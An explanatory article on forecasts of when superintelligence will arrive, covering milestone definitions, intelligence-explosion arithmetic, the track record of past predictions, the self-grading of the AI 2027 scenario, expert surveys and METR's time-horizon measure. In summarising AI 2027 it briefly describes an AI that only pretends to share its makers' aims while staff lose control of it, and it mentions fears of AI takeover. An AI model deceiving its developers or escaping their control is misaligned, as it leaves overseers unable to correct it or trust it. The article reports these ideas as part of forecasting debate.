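# Superintelligence timelines: how credible they are and how they divide AI policy

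## What is a superintelligence timeline, and why does it matter to policy?

A superintelligence timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. AI companies, academics, prediction markets and small research groups produce these forecasts, with dates ranging from 2027 into the next century. The timing matters to governments because such AI could upend economies and militaries, and laws and treaties take years to make.

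The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the word in his book *Superintelligence* for any intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". So, as AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out, a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify.

### The milestones along the way

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term that usually means a system that matches humans at most cognitive work. Definitions differ so much that some forecasters have largely stopped using it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a sequence of narrower milestones instead. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) provides the layoff test for the first milestone.

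| Milestone | In plain words | The test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone codes as productively as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | The AI also has research taste equal to a staff made up entirely of people as good as the top researcher |
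| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom's definition, above | It does those jobs at a level as far above the best human as twice the gap between the best human and the median professional |

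Research taste here means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

Even within this one group, the meanings of these labels have changed. In its earlier work, a SAR had to match a team 30 times as large as the company's best researchers and working 30 times as fast. In the December 2025 model, a SAR only has to match the best researchers, so the old and new SAR dates refer to different events.

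So two people who both say "2030" may disagree a good deal, because one may mean the automated coder and the other superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, put the chance of getting from the first to the second within three years at 60%. Small changes of wording can matter even more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the White House, in which the company used yet another milestone. It expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 and defined it as matching or exceeding Nobel laureates across most disciplines.

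A timeline also depends on which event counts as the arrival of superintelligence. In a November 2026 post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several endpoints that people confuse: when a system with certain abilities exists, when it has some physical effect, when human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and when AI is visibly in charge. The economic upheaval that a finance ministry worries about could come years after a laboratory result.

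### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Most short timelines depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. A company starts by handing much of its coding and experiments to AI, so its next model arrives sooner. That model does a larger share of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Rodriguez warns in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves people less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build its successor. Eventually the AI chooses experiments as well as the best human researcher does, and the company no longer needs people to do the research. If each further doubling of capability then takes less time than the one before, progress becomes extremely fast, which is called an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the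 Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

It is an open question whether each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to AI research will take less time than the one before. Doublings slow down as good ideas become harder to find, but speed up as the AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project expresses the balance as a single number, *b*, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one. If the first doubling takes one year, then *n* doublings take (1 − *b*ⁿ)/(1 − *b*) years. With *b* = 0.7, ten doublings take about 3.2 years, and in theory even an endless series would fit into three years and four months. With *b* = 1.2, ten doublings take about 26 years.

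The group's own models have produced both values. Its April 2025 model had a *b* of roughly 0.7. In the median case of the December 2025 model, with Lifland's settings, improvements in research taste alone gave a *b* of about 1.2, though 38% of the simulations still came out below 1. With a value above 1, the explosion may fizzle until more hardware arrives, but superintelligence is still possible because more computing power can keep progress going where better taste would not be enough.

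### Why the median is not enough

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates, though most people quote it as a single year. That year is usually the median, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before it as after it. The median alone does not determine the chance of an early arrival.

Two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, give their views on superintelligence at the start of 2027. Anna thinks progress will follow a fairly steady trend. Ben thinks an intelligence explosion may already be close, but that if it isn't, some missing ingredient could delay progress for decades.

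| Chance of arrival by the end of | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 5% | 30% |
| 2034 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 95% | 65% |

Ben gives superintelligence within three years six times the probability that Anna does, but he also gives a 35% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2045, against her 5%. A newspaper could still truthfully report that both expect it in 2034. A minister deciding whether to draw up emergency powers needs the first row of the table, while one planning a pension system needs the last.

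Real distributions often look more like Ben's. In December 2025, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The long right tail is typical, because an event that hasn't happened yet can't come earlier than today but could come very late. It also makes the median later than the mode, the single most likely year.

Confusing the mode with the median has already led to a reporting error. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project corrected the Washington Post for comparing the group's new medians with an old date that was a mode, and conceded that it had not presented its old medians very prominently. In a separate error, the Post, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror attributed the default figures on the group's website to Kokotajlo, when they were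 Lifland's.

### Two texts from April 2025

The old date came from *AI 2027*, a scenario that has since come to represent the whole short-timelines camp. Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean published it in 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 onwards. During 2027, the company reaches one milestone after another within months, while a shrinking staff loses control of an AI that only pretends to share its makers' aims. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown".

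Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the rival text, *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades while people stay in control. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They describe what they think is the median outcome but don't assign probabilities to it.

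The two teams later wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which traces much of their disagreement to the feedback loop. According to the essay, the AI 2027 team expects automated research to set off rapid gains, while the AI as Normal Technology team expects a shortage of real-world data and other outside bottlenecks to hold it back. The essay also reports that three members of the AI 2027 team had median dates for strong AGI later than 2027 when they published the scenario: Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031.

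### Forecast, conditional forecast, scenario, warning

A plain forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a date, taking everything into account, including what people may do to prevent it. Scoring a forecast later requires agreement on what counts as the event, which pushes forecasters towards narrow milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters there put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%, but the question defines parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a watered-down definition means little for AI's effects on the world.

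Many of the best-known dates are conditional forecasts, which hold only if some assumption is true. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had long been vague about its own assumption. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Since that update, all its dates have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible.

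The condition can change the probability a lot. A forecaster might give a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of next year if nobody slows development, and a 50% chance that governments or companies will slow it enough to push the milestone past that date. The forecaster's overall probability of a SAR by that date is then 30%. Both figures accurately reflect the forecaster's view, but headline writers will probably use the 60%.

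A scenario describes a single detailed path. Kokotajlo and colleagues call theirs "one of many possible futures", though they also say they aimed for predictive accuracy. Detail makes a scenario easier to examine but less likely to come true as written. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Planners therefore tend to write several scenarios. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* presents five, built on two variables, one of which is whether automated research rapidly increases AI capabilities. A scenario's date may differ from its authors' median forecast, and one failed plot detail is not enough reason to dismiss that forecast.

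Someone giving a warning needs to believe only that a danger is likely enough to act on. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He was not predicting that either would probably happen. The magazine describes such near-term fears as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

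One document can contain several of these. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and then called for such a slowdown. If governments followed that advice and no SAR arrived, the forecast would not have been wrong. As Mother Jones quotes it, Kokotajlo's announcement leaves out that condition and describes the intelligence explosion as "happening in 2027 after all".

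### What the date changes for policy

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties to follow later. The UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. If superintelligence is a year or two away, neither a law nor a treaty like these is likely to be finished in time, leaving only what company boards and heads of government can do quickly. If it is thirty years away, there is time to pass a law, see where it fails and amend it.

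The expected date therefore affects which measures look sensible. Lifland and his co-authors, who expect a SAR in 2027, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Small states face the same choice. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if it is exceptional. Some laws do not depend on the date. A review of the Narayanan and Kapoor essay in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

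A late median doesn't settle the matter either, as Ben's column shows. One reader who commented on *Broad timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, accepts many of its points but still thinks most people should work on the short end of the range. The reader argues that effort achieves more there because less will have changed by then and because early arrival is more dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it depends on superintelligence arriving after 2027, and also if it has no fallback in case superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of that year.

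## How have earlier forecasts of machine intelligence fared?

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and all the famous dates that have passed were too early. In the last few years, though, forecasters have often underestimated what AI would soon be able to do.

### The best-known dates

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended, but no one did. He was more accurate about the method. He expected the machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading systems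 are very large artificial neural networks.

Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist who helped found AI, was less cautious. According to *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list of failed forecasts, he wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". The line probably comes from *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), although *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to another of his books. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

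The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge worded his forecast more carefully. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The critic Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years. To avoid a moving date, Vinge added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range he gave runs to the end of 2030.

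Vinge's forecast relied mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described a scenario that would prove him wrong, in which hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made two well-known forecasts whose dates have not yet passed. He predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation (Armstrong and Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI*, 2012). According to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, he expects the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms society, around 2045.

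In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Only the first of those dates has passed, and the median respondent thought such a machine was unlikely by then.

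### What 95 predictions had in common

Famous quotations are a poor sample of past forecasts because people remember the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, and the median expert's answer in a survey. If a forecaster spoke only of superintelligence, or of something short of human level, he used that date without adjusting it. Armstrong made all the judgement calls himself, including how to treat phrases such as "during this century", and his method discarded any uncertainty the forecasters had expressed.

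Experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. There was some truth in the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years after they were made, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The usual explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off for anyone to check during their career. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster only "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates, but they found it more troubling that the experts' pattern was almost identical to that of non-experts.

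They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had predicted that AI would arrive within five years of their expected death.

Research on expert judgement gives a reason to expect AI researchers to do no better than journalists at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Knowing how to build a neural network doesn't help much with this prediction, because human-level AI has never existed and the forecaster may wait decades for the answer.

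Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is a large amount of known work, from "insight", which requires new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take, and even video-game studios don't usually miss their release dates by extreme margins. Nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof needs an idea that no one has had. Many AI forecasters have argued that AI will arrive once computers match the brain's processing power. This argument treats AI as grind and works only if no new insight is needed, which these forecasters often didn't try to show. The question of whether new insight is needed also applies to forecasts today that extend a trend in computing power up to superintelligence.

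Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and their dates had clustered about as far ahead as those of the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala infer that newer forecasters may be making the same mistakes as earlier ones. But only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failed group necessarily excluded anyone who had named a distant year.

The database also over-represents people who wanted to publish a prediction. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and his results suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. He surveyed about ten times as many people as had made the well-known public predictions before 1980, but Armstrong's scoring counts his whole survey as one prediction. So the profession as a whole may have been much less over-optimistic than its most quoted members.

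### Forecasts that were too slow

Survey dates have recently been moving closer. AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the survey published in September 2026. The expected wait therefore fell from 38 years to 24 and then to 16, whereas it would have stayed the same if AI were always twenty years away. Even so, a wait of 16 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular.

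These revisions don't show that the new forecasts are right. The respondents have also been wrong about smaller milestones, predicting some too late and others too early. According to a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, they expected AI to write simple programs such as a sorting algorithm in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans in mid-2021, but none could when the magazine published the table.

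The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a cleaner test, since its participants gave probabilities for outcomes that anyone could later check. The 2022 tournament included 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests). The organisers published the first results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, after 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, four of them about AI performance.

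| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

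The superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Bad luck could explain one event with a 2.3% chance, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to it. The four aren't independent tests, though, because they all depended on the same rapid progress in language models.

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Participants also overestimated direct air capture of carbon dioxide by a factor of more than thirty. Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but still did not beat trend extrapolation.

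By 2025 forecasters had partly caught up, and some had overshot. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 81%. The same respondents predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, also found some overshooting but argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of it.

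Individual enthusiasts did much worse. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several of their claims. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the reviewer judged mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous unsolved question in mathematics) in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, defining AGI as a program that could prove theorems as competently as he could. Neither McLau's nor Taelin's prediction came true.

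### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusual among AI scenarios because it includes many figures that readers could check within months. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of progress on each measure with the pace in the scenario. Combining the measures, the group found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
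|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over its closest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on some debatable choices, including averaging over categories of prediction. If the group had counted every prediction equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. But seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which the group considers less informative than what AI can do.

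Another result depends on which forecast curve is used for comparison. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. At an 80% success rate, time horizons for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario's timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained a graphing error.

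The scenario starts in April 2025 and puts the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months until the start of 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months until its end become about 51, so the rise runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for that it arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. In July 2026 it revised the overall pace to "more like 75%". Without the allowance for slower growth, that would put the rise between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

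Progress can be slower than in the AI 2027 scenario without being slower than its authors expected. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but no longer was by the time they published. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of the scenario's authors described it as roughly their 80th percentile for aggressiveness, meaning they gave only about a 20% chance to progress at least that fast.

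Critics' more serious complaint is that the average hides the most important measure. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research. A critic at the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's own grade on this measure was only 17%, and that the 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the 17% came mainly from a change in their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, for example, that forecasters believe AI makes research 20% faster today and predict 40% in a year. They later learn that the true starting figure was 4%, and after a year it has reached 24%. The speed-up has grown by the 20 percentage points they predicted, but measured from their mistaken starting estimate, it has grown by only 4 points, or 20% of the predicted growth.

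The reply is fair about the rate of progress, but the lower level still counts against the scenario. A company whose AI makes research 24% faster is further from an intelligence explosion than one whose AI makes it 40% faster, even if both speedups are growing at similar rates. The AI Futures Project said that its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, which amounts to a delay of most of a year.

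The data were also poor. METR's randomised trial in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in coding. The trial had not come out when the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, and the group admitted in a reply to a reader that it "really" wished it had better estimates. The situation did not change until November 2026, when new evidence on the research speed-up led the group to bring its dates forward.

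Other objections concern what the grading can test. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories. In the first, AI improves fairly normally until early 2027, and in the second it takes over most white-collar work in a short time. A good score on the first story is little evidence for the second. The critic who wrote the post similarly argued that people who believe in an AI explosion and people who doubt it expect much the same events until AI is already very powerful. Lifland disagreed. He thought careful observers could find useful evidence earlier, but he worried that people would not change their views in response because the evidence might not be obvious.

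The group also graded its own predictions, some of which were vague. It judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace, including one that companies would update their models "frequently", a word it never defined. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* added that nobody can yet grade the scenario's claims about whether an AI truly shares its makers' aims.

Revenue is the best evidence in the scenario's favour. Kokotajlo reported in the discussion at Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue had kept growing after the grading and moved further ahead of the scenario. He considers revenue a fairly direct sign of what AI can do in the real world. The critic agreed that combined annualised revenue of around $60 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic was enormous for such a young technology. But he thought it was low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggested, and took the gap as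 a sign that businesses find AI hard to use or that test scores overstate its abilities.

### Does past failure discredit today's dates?

It is natural to conclude that current AI forecasts are wrong because earlier ones were. Luke Muehlhauser had often met the argument that the field is prone to repeated hype. In a study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, he asked whether people should adjust their present views to correct for patterns in earlier AI predictions (Muehlhauser, 2016).

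These forecasts are good evidence against trusting a date merely because an expert gave it. Simon was one of the field's most distinguished researchers, and he was wrong by decades. Armstrong and Sotala found no group of forecasters who stood out from the rest. A confident claim that superintelligence will arrive in a particular year deserves suspicion unless the forecaster can support it with more than intuition.

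Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, can turn this track record into a rough forecast. After *n* years without the event, the chance of another *m* years without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop in 1956, 70 years ago, so the chance of another ten years without superintelligence is 71/81, or about 88%. The remaining 12% chance that it arrives is not negligible, but it is far below what many AI forecasters now say. The formula is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the subject. It doesn't account for the fact that computers are vastly more powerful than in 1966 and far more people work on AI.

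The record is also lopsided because early dates are tested first. Anyone who predicted in 1965 that superintelligence would arrive by 1985 has been proved wrong, but anyone who predicted 2200 can't be until superintelligence arrives or 2200 passes. Until then, any list of failed dates will contain only early ones, even if the people who named late dates were just as biased. Such a list can show that some people were too optimistic, but not that forecasters in general are.

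Narrow, short-range questions don't have this problem, because AI can pass a test sooner or later than expected within a few years. Forecasts on these questions have missed in both directions, but the larger misses since 2020 have mostly come from expecting progress to be too slow. One example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that better algorithms would make AI training 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. She had taken her estimate mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already found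 most of the easy improvements.

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI exam scores would rise, but this doesn't show that they also underestimate how soon superintelligence will arrive. A writer for Epoch AI notes that a person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks measure little that matters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

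In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) came to a similarly modest conclusion about long-range forecasting in general. He found it difficult to learn much from past attempts to predict events at least ten years ahead. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and even precise ones could be hard to check. In 1967, for example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that people would "substantially" solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, but it isn't clear what would have counted as success or what year the deadline was.

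Armstrong and Sotala advised becoming much less certain about any AI date, rather than adding twenty years to it. Someone who follows this advice would assign more probability to 2060 than the most excited forecasters do, but also more to 2028 than someone who expects every prediction to fail. The tournament will provide another test in 2030, when it scores a question on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

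## How are today's forecasts made, and what dates did they give before November 2026?

Most AI dates in public debate come from expert panels, forecasting websites open to anyone, or mathematical models that extend a measured trend. In the summer of 2026, the best-known panel gave a date of about 2050, while the best-known model gave dates around the end of this decade. The gap comes partly from real disagreement and partly from forecasters predicting different events.

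### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers for forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May 2026, which included a question about AGI.

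To meet the institute's standard, an AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. An AI that did this in law and programming but not in architecture would not qualify.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

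Quoting these years without the 80% overstates the chance of AGI by each date. Someone who held all the experts' median views would give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). They would reach an even chance some time between 2050 and 2065.

The demanding definition explains only part of the late date. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for machines that outperform people at every task, a standard that sounds at least as demanding.

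Because the question depends on what most of the panel will agree, it also measures what panellists expect their colleagues to think. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it, should answer 2045. An earlier LEAP survey had a similar problem because it asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the closest to reality. The institute later reworded a report that had presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) adds that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, so people who expected much less had no suitable option.

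Panels' forecasts can also become outdated quickly. In the 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks as long as 3.4 hours 80% of the time, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### Open forecasting platforms

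On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, so the site's combined community forecast responds to news much faster than a survey does. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each from nearly 2,000 forecasters. Many of the same people probably answered both questions, so the four-year gap is mostly because the second milestone is harder to reach.

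Like other scored forecasts, these tend to cover narrow milestones that a moderator can check. Forecasters also choose whether to take part, so a median can move because the participants have changed.

Forecasts have generally moved towards earlier dates. In its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all five shortened their estimates in recent years. It considers none of the groups especially reliable and concludes that their forecasts together neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

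### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters who build models need a number that rises steadily as AI improves. The most widely used is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

To find the horizon, METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current set of 228, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable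 human time, it uses an estimate.

The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the length of the task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation, which simplifies to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of four hours if β is 1, but only one hour if β is 0.5. An employer who can't easily check the AI's work will care more about the 80% figure.

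A "time horizon" measures tasks by how long they take people, though many people misread it as how long an AI can work on its own. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

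METR also times people who are new to each task, as a freelancer or new employee would be. Someone who knows a company's code well might need far less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work by an experienced employee. Most jobs are messier than the tests, and AI does worse on messy tasks. Horizons in other fields can be much shorter. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

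### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model sometimes fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

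METR also doesn't know exactly how long the longest tasks take, because it has measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR estimates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. Estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high, which would raise the best models' horizons.

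Near the top of the range, the estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR tried changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few strange failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks. In a separate check, leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

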